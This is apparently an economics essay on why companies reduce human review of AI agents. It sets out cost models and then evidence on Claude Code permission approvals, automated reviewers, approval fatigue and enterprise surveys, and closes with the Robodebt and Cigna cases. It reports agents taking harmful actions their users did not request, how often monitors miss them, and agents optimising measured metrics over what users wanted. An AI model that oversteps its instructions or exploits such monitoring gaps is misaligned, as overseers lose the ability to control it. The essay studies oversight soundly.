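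But a company that trusts its agent more may also give it more important work. If the new agent handles larger payments, so that an error costs $5,000, a review is worth $7 again. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, uses a model to show that better predictions let people make riskier decisions, which could make outcomes more variable. A company that stopped reviewing small payments should therefore reconsider when the payments get larger, even if the agent is no less accurate.

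### When someone else bears the loss

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who made the choice. When an agent pays the wrong account, the unpaid supplier may suffer more than the company that runs the agent. Suppose 80% of the $2,000 loss falls on others. Reviewing the old agent's work still prevents $7 of loss, but the company would have borne only $1.40 of that, so it never pays $5 for a review.

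| Error rate | Company's share of the loss | Review's value to the company | Review's value to everyone | Company reviews? | Worth $5 overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | $7.00 | $7.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2% | 100% | $2.80 | $2.80 | No | No |
| 0.5% | 20% | $1.40 | $7.00 | No | Yes |
| 0.2% | 20% | $0.56 | $2.80 | No | No |

The company makes the wrong choice only when the agent errs 0.5% of the time and others bear most of the loss. More generally, counting everyone's losses, a review is worth its cost whenever the error rate is above about 0.36%, but a company that bears a fifth of the loss won't pay for one until the rate is above about 1.8%. Between those rates, the company skips reviews that are worth their cost overall. Greater accuracy eventually solves the problem, provided the losses don't grow. Until then, an outsider would have trouble telling a harmful cut in reviews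 from an efficient one, because in both cases the company can truthfully say that its agent rarely makes mistakes.

### When customers can't see the checking

Competition can remove a review even when customers bear the whole loss from errors and would pay for the review. Suppose two firms sell a payment service using the old agent, which costs each of them $2 per payment. One firm also reviews every payment, so it must charge at least $7. Its customers lose another $3 on average from errors the reviewers miss, for a total of $10. The other firm charges $2 and its customers lose $10 on average to errors, for a total of $12. The reviewed service is the better buy, but customers who can't tell which firm reviews its payments can compare only the prices, $7 and $2.

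The careful firm can advertise its reviews, but so can a firm that doesn't do them. Customers who can't tell which firm actually does reviews have little reason to pay extra, much as used-car buyers won't pay a good car's price if they can't tell it from a bad one. The careful firm must then drop its reviews or lose its customers.

Customers may not learn the difference from experience either. Someone who makes 100 payments a year would see an error about once every two years with the cheap firm and once every seven years with the careful one, so it could take decades to tell them apart. A corporation that makes 100,000 payments a year would see about 500 errors from the cheap firm and 150 from the careful one. Competition should therefore threaten oversight more in services for households and small businesses than in services for large clients, who can also demand to inspect the supplier's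 procedures. Many people, like most participants in the Australian study of breast cancer screening, don't even know what checking they get.

If most of the loss falls on third parties, even customers who know what each firm does will save money by choosing the less careful one. When four-fifths of the loss falls on others, a customer of the careful firm pays $7 and loses another 60 cents, while a customer of the cheap firm, which does no reviews, pays $2 and loses another $2. The customer therefore saves $3.60 by choosing the cheap firm. Companies racing to develop more capable AI may face the same pressure to cut oversight.

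### What a cheaper agent changes

If the agent's cost falls from $20 to $2 per task, a $5 review rises from 20% of the total cost to 71%. But the agent's price doesn't affect whether the review is worthwhile. The review still costs $5 and prevents the same loss, so a manager who weighed that cost against that loss would make the same decision as before.

Managers who need to cut a budget often start with the largest item, which review has just become. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer reviews, but it relies on managers making a mistake. Two other effects could reduce reviews even if managers make no mistake.

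One reason is that companies delegate more tasks when each one costs less. A company that spends $20,000 a month on 1,000 tasks at $20 each pays another $5,000 for 83 hours of review, or $5 per task. At $2 per task, the same $20,000 buys 10,000 tasks, and reviewing them all costs $50,000 and takes 833 hours, the work of about five full-time employees. If each review is worth $7, the company should still pay for all of them, but it has to find and train the reviewers. If good reviewers are scarce, their wages will rise until some reviews cost more than they are worth.

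A cheap agent also makes it profitable to automate tasks of little value. No company would pay $20 to automate a task worth $6 to it, but it might pay $2, particularly if others bear most of the losses from errors. With an error rate of 0.5%, the company's share of the expected loss is $2, so its total cost is $4 and its profit is $2. Other people lose $8 on average, which is more than the company gains. A review would raise the company's cost to $7.60, so automating the task is profitable only if nobody checks it.

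*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) The cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and on how long they must wait to see whether the work was any good. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

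The theory helps explain which AI products became popular first. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code produce results a person can judge in seconds. For a long report or a month of automated purchasing, c is much higher. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone", and they argue that companies have good private reasons to deploy agents there unchecked. In their account, the agents do well on what the company measures but fail at what people wanted, and much of the resulting risk falls on others.

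They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Accountants and programmers learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work when they are junior, so automating that work leaves fewer experts later. Meanwhile, senior staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. In the review model, c would rise and d would fall as agents took on more work.

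These predictions are theoretical and depend heavily on verification remaining limited by human time. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that make agents' work easier to inspect and in simulated practice to train experts faster. If these investments succeed, the gap could grow more slowly or even shrink.

### Keeping the reviewer interested

The model treats d, the chance of catching an error, as fixed, but it depends on the reviewer's effort. People who rely on an AI system may "fall asleep at the wheel" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020). We need evidence on laws that require human review to know whether reviewers' attention really declines, but economic theory can show how such a decline would affect the decision to use AI.

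*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization that decides whether a person or an AI gets the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the organization wants, but the person has to be motivated to find out how good the options are. When the organization wants that effort, it is more likely to give the person authority and to invest less in making the AI reliable. It may even adopt a biased AI. Presumably a person takes more care when her decision counts and she can't assume the AI is right.

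Human oversight can therefore cost much more than $5. If an employee knows that the agent is nearly always right and that her manager will side with it, she might catch 20% of its errors instead of 70%, and a review of the old agent's work would be worth only $2. To keep her attentive, the company might have to let her overrule an agent that usually chooses better than she does, or use a less reliable agent. If it refuses to do either, the review may cost more than it's worth.

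### What agents can do, and what they cost

If the review model is right, companies will stop checking once errors become rare, but errors are still common on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the task length at which an agent fails half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on difficult tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the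 task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks still fails on the rest, and everyday work is often less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of tasks the company's agents completed for its researchers rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success also varied by type of work, from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models.

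In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An estimate extrapolated from METR's results is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own work, so the OpenAI figure must be about 12 minutes. That figure may be low partly because researchers hand over some tasks that are badly specified or impossible, but someone still has to check those tasks.

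At these failure rates, a review is easily worth its cost. Suppose an agent fails at half its three-hour tasks, an unnoticed failure wastes $400 of later work, and a reviewer catches 70% of failures. Each review then saves $140 on average, enough to pay a researcher $100 an hour for 1.4 hours. Successful tasks often need people too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cites an earlier OpenAI report covering six months, in which more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People have the most incentive to stop checking short, routine tasks, where agents seldom fail.

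Agents can also cost much more than the $2 in the example. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and some used up to $23,000. Emberson tracks the growth of these amounts in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower, but other companies do pay such prices. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, Landymore (2026) reports that an Nvidia vice president said his team's computing cost far more than its employees, and that some heavy users elsewhere ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month. Nvidia makes AI chips, so its teams are hardly typical, but Landymore also reports that Uber's engineers had used up the company's entire 2026 AI budget by the spring.

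When the AI is this expensive, human review is a small part of the total cost. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median of $2,400 by that average gives roughly $420 for an eight-hour day of agent work, though mixing a median with an average makes this imprecise. An hour of human review at $100 would add less than a quarter to that cost.

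But the researcher may run out of time before the company runs out of money. Those 5.7 workdays come to about 46 hours. If she spent one minute reviewing for every ten minutes that an agent ran, she would need more than four and a half hours a day, and if the running time doubled, she would need over nine. Running time is a crude measure of how much she has to check, since an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish. Still, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Beyond research work, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that more than 10% of people who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

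Companies could respond by hiring more reviewers, but OpenAI's staff seem willing to trade colleagues for agents. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to choose which colleagues to lose. A team that made this trade would have fewer people to check more work.

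### Can AI do the checking?

AI could also lower the cost of a review. Suppose a second AI checks each payment made by the old agent for 20 cents and catches half the errors. This check is worth $5, so the company buys it. Now 0.25% of payments contain an undetected error, and a human review is worth $3.50, which is less than it costs, so the company stops using human reviewers. Checks and missed errors together cost it $5.20 per payment, compared with $8 when employees did the checking. More errors get through (25 in 10,000 instead of 15), but if the company bears the loss, this is another efficient reduction in human review.

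The calculation is wrong if the two AIs make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems may share blind spots. If the checker actually catches only 10% of the errors, 45 in 10,000 get through and the total cost is $9.20, more than when employees did the work. A human review would be worth $6.30, but the company doesn't know that and has already stopped doing it.

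The company could find out by having employees recheck 2% of payments, at an average cost of only 10 cents per payment. But a 2% sample of 10,000 payments would contain about one error, far too few to judge the checker. A bank with millions of payments could learn a great deal from the same test. A small company would do better to plant a hundred errors and see how many the checker finds, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

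Blind spots matter less when a computer program checks the work by fixed rules, because the program doesn't share the AI model's habits of reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by an AI model, many with formal versions that a program can verify line by line. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that faster AI research could create a similar burden of checking elsewhere.

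Few business decisions can be formally proved correct, and AI is weaker where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best designs are now "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it. AI will probably take over checking first where answers are easy to verify, which would leave people with the reviews that take longest.

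### Rare disasters

So far we have assumed that every error costs $2,000. But the worst errors may cost thousands of times more, and a company that looks only at the typical loss will stop reviewing too soon. Suppose that, besides its ordinary mistakes, the new agent has a one-in-a-million chance per payment of making a $10 million error, and that a reviewer would catch 70% of these errors too. Catching them adds an average of $7 to the value of each review, bringing it to $9.80, so the company should go back to checking every payment.

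Nobody knows whether the chance of a disaster is really one in a million. Even after 300,000 payments without one, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from zero to one in 100,000, and at the high end the review would be worth over $70. A good safety record must therefore be much longer to justify dropping reviews meant to catch rare errors than to justify dropping those meant to catch common ones.

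A company also can't lose more than it has. To a company worth $1 million, preventing the $10 million disaster is worth only 70 cents per payment, because nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people. Liability or insurance might correct this, but without them, companies with fewer assets have less reason to guard against very large losses.

Managers may be more cautious than this arithmetic implies. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four AI models rate how much harm an AI failure would do in each of 2,087 work activities, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). They then asked 31 experts to rate a sample. On the activities where the models disagreed most, experts in law, management and related fields gave an average rating of 2.86, and the models 2.51. In interviews, the experts described lawsuits and deaths as a different category from ordinary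 business losses. These opinions about risk don't show what the experts' companies would do to save money. Gao and Huang also calculate that the riskiest work will resist automation, but they assume this in their model by limiting how far companies will automate it.

Human review of every task is also an expensive way to prevent a rare disaster. A bank can block any payment above $50,000 until a person approves it, which limits the loss from a single error and requires only a few reviews. Such limits work less well when an agent can do damage in small steps, for example by making thousands of wrong $500 payments. They also work less well when the agent's actions have no dollar amount, such as deleting records or sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

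## Are people and firms supervising AI agents less?

Most of what we know about how people supervise AI agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Much of the data is about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that light supervision is safe. But it can also see what its users do, which is better evidence than survey answers.

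### Five ways to supervise an agent

A programmer who asks an agent to repair a website's payment page can supervise it in several ways:

| Way of supervising | What the person does | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Answers every request to run a command or change a file | Seconds per request, with dozens or hundreds of requests a day |
| Approving a plan | Reads the proposed steps before the work starts | Perhaps a few minutes per task |
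| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work and stops the agent if it goes wrong | As long as the agent runs |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reads or tests the finished work | Grows with the amount of work |
| Leaving checks to another AI | Steps in only when the AI reviewer asks | Almost none, plus a small computing cost |

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day. A programmer who thinks about each request for 30 seconds spends 50 minutes on them, which costs about $83 if her time is worth $100 an hour. If she clicks "approve" after three seconds, she spends five minutes, or about $8. That saving gives her a reason to hurry even if the agent's price never changes.

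Reviewing all of an agent's work afterwards can be impossible. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated how long the company's employees would need to read all the text their agents produce in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results as 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the text. Much of it probably doesn't need reading, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

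### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people read the requests, a researcher has to slip in one they should refuse.

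Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

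People may be more careful at work than these testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Differences between testers could also explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%, since those who click fastest reach their fiftieth request soonest. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for this kind of approval to be a reliable safeguard.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. The 39% shows that people read plans and act on what they read, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because many of them may reject a plan when they want the work done differently. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people usually make most decisions about what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to the agent.

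Many users have stopped answering individual permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026.

### From approving to interrupting

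Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

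Anthropic concludes that experienced users are replacing step-by-step approval with active monitoring, not giving up oversight. That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions is weak evidence for it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is a form of oversight. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people wanted to take the next step themselves. The technology site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

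The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more relaxed about supervising it from the start.

An agent is easy to watch when it stops often, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Few people would watch a screen for that long if they were using the agent to free up time for other work.

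People also supervised agents less on complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. These figures are approximate because Claude classified the actions without access to later reviews. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, step-by-step approval is least common on long tasks, where agents fail most often.

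In the review model, a company can reasonably check less when its agents make fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Managing agents becomes a job

Anthropic's staff may be spending less effort on each action, but they spend more on managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues measured this "meta-work", which rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*) over six months (Neely, 2026, *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*).

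This figure doesn't show that people spend twice as much time checking, because it measures a share of sessions rather than working hours and counts more than checking. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, explains that an automated classifier judged a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It counted a session as meta-work if the employee was planning or reviewing other agents' work, building dashboards to monitor agents, writing reusable instructions for Claude or documenting how to work with it. Writing better instructions may prevent errors, but it doesn't involve checking an agent's work.

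Even so, the increase is large, and agents were also working more. The agents that employees ran interactively first worked more hours than the employees themselves in March 2026, and by August they worked six hours for every employee hour. The amount of meta-work must therefore have grown much faster than its share. Some employees automate part of this meta-work. Hochstein describes an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and agents that review one another's output.

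Agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Neely objects that this measure counts people as bottlenecks even when they have gone home for the night, and that one company's data can't support a general rule. It is also unclear how much a waiting agent costs. A company pays no salary for an idle agent, and may be better off letting it wait than rushing the only person who understands the work.

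### What companies say they allow

In three monthly surveys, the technology publication VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change live software or systems after automated tests but no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of companies using autonomous agents in July already allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, 56% did. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

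The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked for companies without autonomous agents, so the 56% comes from about 118 people. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. If July's sample was similar, the true fall could be between 7 and 31 points.

But each month, a different group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part, so the samples weren't random. Plumb notes that more of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but that the figure fell within this group too, from 88% to 61%. That difference therefore doesn't explain the drop, but others could. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped that month, from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents probably came from rather different companies.

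VentureBeat's earlier survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), covered 157 companies in June. Two-thirds of them allowed unreviewed changes or were working toward them. A repost of the findings, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, puts the share at 66% and describes the results as "directional, not precise". The shares across the three surveys are therefore 66%, 75% and 56%, in order. If VentureBeat counted the same kinds of company each time, the ten-point fall from June to August could be due to chance. Two months' results are poor evidence that firms are either retreating from automation or steadily abandoning human review.

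The question also combines what companies do now with what they plan to do. In August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for certain low-risk agents or changes. A company that lets an agent correct spelling on its website would count. When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, more than any other option.

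Respondents to a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, said people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Anthropic similarly saw signs of human involvement in 73% of actions. Neither figure measures how carefully people checked, and a programmer who clicks "approve" after three seconds may well count as having verified the decision.

Some companies also can't tell how much checking they need. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages and 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. A manager can't work out what a review is worth without an estimate of how often the agents make mistakes.

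### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers design agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents repeatedly ask for permission, often for steps that are hard to judge without following the whole plan. People pay less attention after many requests in a row (approval fatigue) and tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

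Over time, people who stop doing a task themselves lose the skill to judge whether it is done well. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues, who summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", also suggest that training could lead people to check agents' work even less. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor agents that write confident, easy-to-skim plans.

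Their paper argues a position from existing research and contains no new data. Anthropic's results support parts of it. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, as approval fatigue would predict. But they missed about 83% even early in a session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main reason they failed. They may have learned to click through such requests in earlier work, or a single command may be hard to judge on its own. Both explanations suggest the requests are badly designed, but only the first involves people getting worse at oversight by doing it.

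The 39% of plans that users reject is also hard to reconcile with a general decline in judgment. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize. The shift from approving actions to interrupting agents looks like adaptation, but nobody has shown that interrupting catches as many serious errors as careful approval would.

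There is less evidence about skills. Anthropic studied its own staff and found that some worried about losing the ability to critique the agent's code. According to Park, however, Wilmers and colleagues found that the company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. That is reassuring about the code, but most of the people checking it learned to program before they had agents. The share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires has since fallen from 27% to 9%, so any loss of expertise might take years to show. The feedback loop through training is still a hypothesis.

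Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. A reviewer could write down her own judgment before seeing the agent's, or approve related actions together. Her employer could plant errors to see if she notices them, rotate her to other work, and make sure she doesn't benefit from approving. Reviewing actions in batches may save time, but most of the other remedies cost money or slow the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a developer who adds such features could lose customers to one who doesn't.

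### Cost, speed, trust or habit?

Subscribers pay the same whether or not they read an agent's requests, so price can't directly explain why users approve them unread. Skipping the reading saves them time. An Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Among business customers, people who left the checking to an automated reviewer completed about 25% more code changes than others, but they chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

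The software company StrongDM is an extreme case of reduced supervision. Under its rules, quoted in Willison (2026), people may not write or review code, and engineers have room for improvement if they haven't each spent at least $1,000 a day on AI. StrongDM evidently cares more about saving its engineers' time than about cutting its AI bill, and hopes that automated testing can replace their reviews.

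Trust also plays a part. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever it released a better model, which suggests that users were gradually becoming more confident or more ambitious. But companies also remove human review without full trust. Only one in twenty companies in VentureBeat's June survey fully trusted automated evaluation, yet two-thirds relied on it for some changes or planned to. Fortune (2025) reports that in a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. A company doesn't need complete trust to automate a low-risk task. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* also found that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in use were the most likely to remove people from reviews. Those companies may use agents more, which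 would give them more failures and more reason to automate reviews.

The clearest sign of habit is the testers' falling catch rate. People read less carefully as a session went on, even though the agent's price and the time needed to read a request stayed the same. Trust may also be part of the explanation, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has some reason to expect another.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most of its subscribers for the extra computing that the automated reviewer uses, and a week later it made that reviewer the default for new sessions. The number of people who switched to it during that week would roughly show how much the charge had mattered, though the announcement itself would have encouraged some of them. A better experiment would randomly vary the charge, and separately pay some programmers a bonus for each planted error they caught. If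 the bonus helped them catch many more errors, the problem would be weak incentives. If it didn't, stronger incentives would achieve little, and developers would need to change what they ask people to approve.

### When an AI reviewer can replace a person

In the experiment with paid testers, Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the reviewer caught but only about 5% of those it missed, so many of the same commands were hard for both to catch.

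Whether those few extra catches are worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed command could do. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and, as in the earlier example, a quick human check costs 8 cents and a careful one 83 cents. Suppose also that the careful reviewer catches 70% of the dangerous commands the AI misses, which is optimistic given how hard they seem to be to catch.

| Check | Value if the loss is $10,000 | Value if the loss is $1 million |
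|---|---|---|
| Quick human check alone | $0.14 | $13.60 |
| AI check alone | $0.89 | $89.00 |
| Quick human check added to the AI | under $0.01 | $0.57 |
| Careful human check added to the AI | $0.08 | $7.70 |

With $10,000 at stake, a quick human check is worth its 8 cents if there is no other safeguard. If an AI reviewer is already in place, neither a quick nor a careful human check is worth adding. With $1 million at stake, both are worth adding, and the careful check is much better value. A company is therefore likely to save money and prevent more harm if it replaces quick approvals of routine commands with an AI reviewer, but it could lose far more than it saves if it removes a careful human reviewer from its most important systems.

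Anthropic's earlier tests support the same conclusion. The automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who had approved every action carefully.

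The reviewer's 17% miss rate was partly the developer's choice. A fast filter first flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then decides whether to block it. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second check cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Automated review still involves a tradeoff between convenience and safety, but the developer now makes it once for all users, who previously made it themselves each time they were asked to approve an action.

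Evidence from real sessions also favors automated review, though less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose which kind of review to use. If cautious people kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain such actions more often even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

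The agent and its reviewer could share blind spots here too, because both were Claude models in the version Anthropic described. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but this doesn't help if both models misinterpret the same instruction. Neely also points out that people learn what a system does by reading every output early in a deployment, a benefit that counts of blocked commands don't measure.

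Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Under manual approval, the agent asked before each of those changes. With the automated reviewer as the default, programmers who want to follow the advice have to recognize beforehand which tasks are dangerous enough to review themselves.

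## What happened when other industries cut human supervision to save money?

Programmers have supervised AI agents for only a few years, too short a time to show what happens when the supervision stops. Governments, insurers, airlines and railroads have been replacing people with automation for much longer. In some cases, investigators later found out who removed the human check and why.

### Debt notices without an officer

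Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. When tax records suggested that someone had earned more than they reported, an officer used to investigate before the government claimed any money back. Under Robodebt, a computer averaged the person's yearly income over 26 fortnights and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what they had reported, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

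Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The computer spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, which puts A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. It then wrongly calculates that she owes money. An officer who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake.

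The documented purpose of Robodebt was to save money. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. The savings were to come from recovering overpayments, so lower wage costs were only part of the appeal. Once a debt notice cost almost nothing to produce, the department could pursue far more people than its officers could have investigated.

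About 526,000 people received robodebt notices. According to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Some took out loans or drew on retirement savings to pay. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving a notice. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and the Australian Government's *Government Response* repeats that verdict. The affair ended in a A$1.2 billion settlement, and the government has since created thousands of permanent public service jobs.

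The payments company in the earlier example lost money whenever an error got through, so it had some reason to keep checking. The department had the opposite incentive, because a false debt brought in money if the recipient paid it, and an officer who caught the mistake would have reduced the savings.

Administrative tribunals did catch mistakes. They rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner's remarks on how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal, and how far they had gone to oblige ministers on "a quest for savings".

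### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before it refuses to pay on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained. A program called PXDX compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any combination that was not on Cigna's list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

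At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, and doctors complained that this was too short to do a good job, according to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance. At four minutes each, the PXDX denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of about 60 doctors for the two months.

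Rejecting a claim in the normal way could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. With PXDX, it could refuse them cheaply. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the system's development, said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

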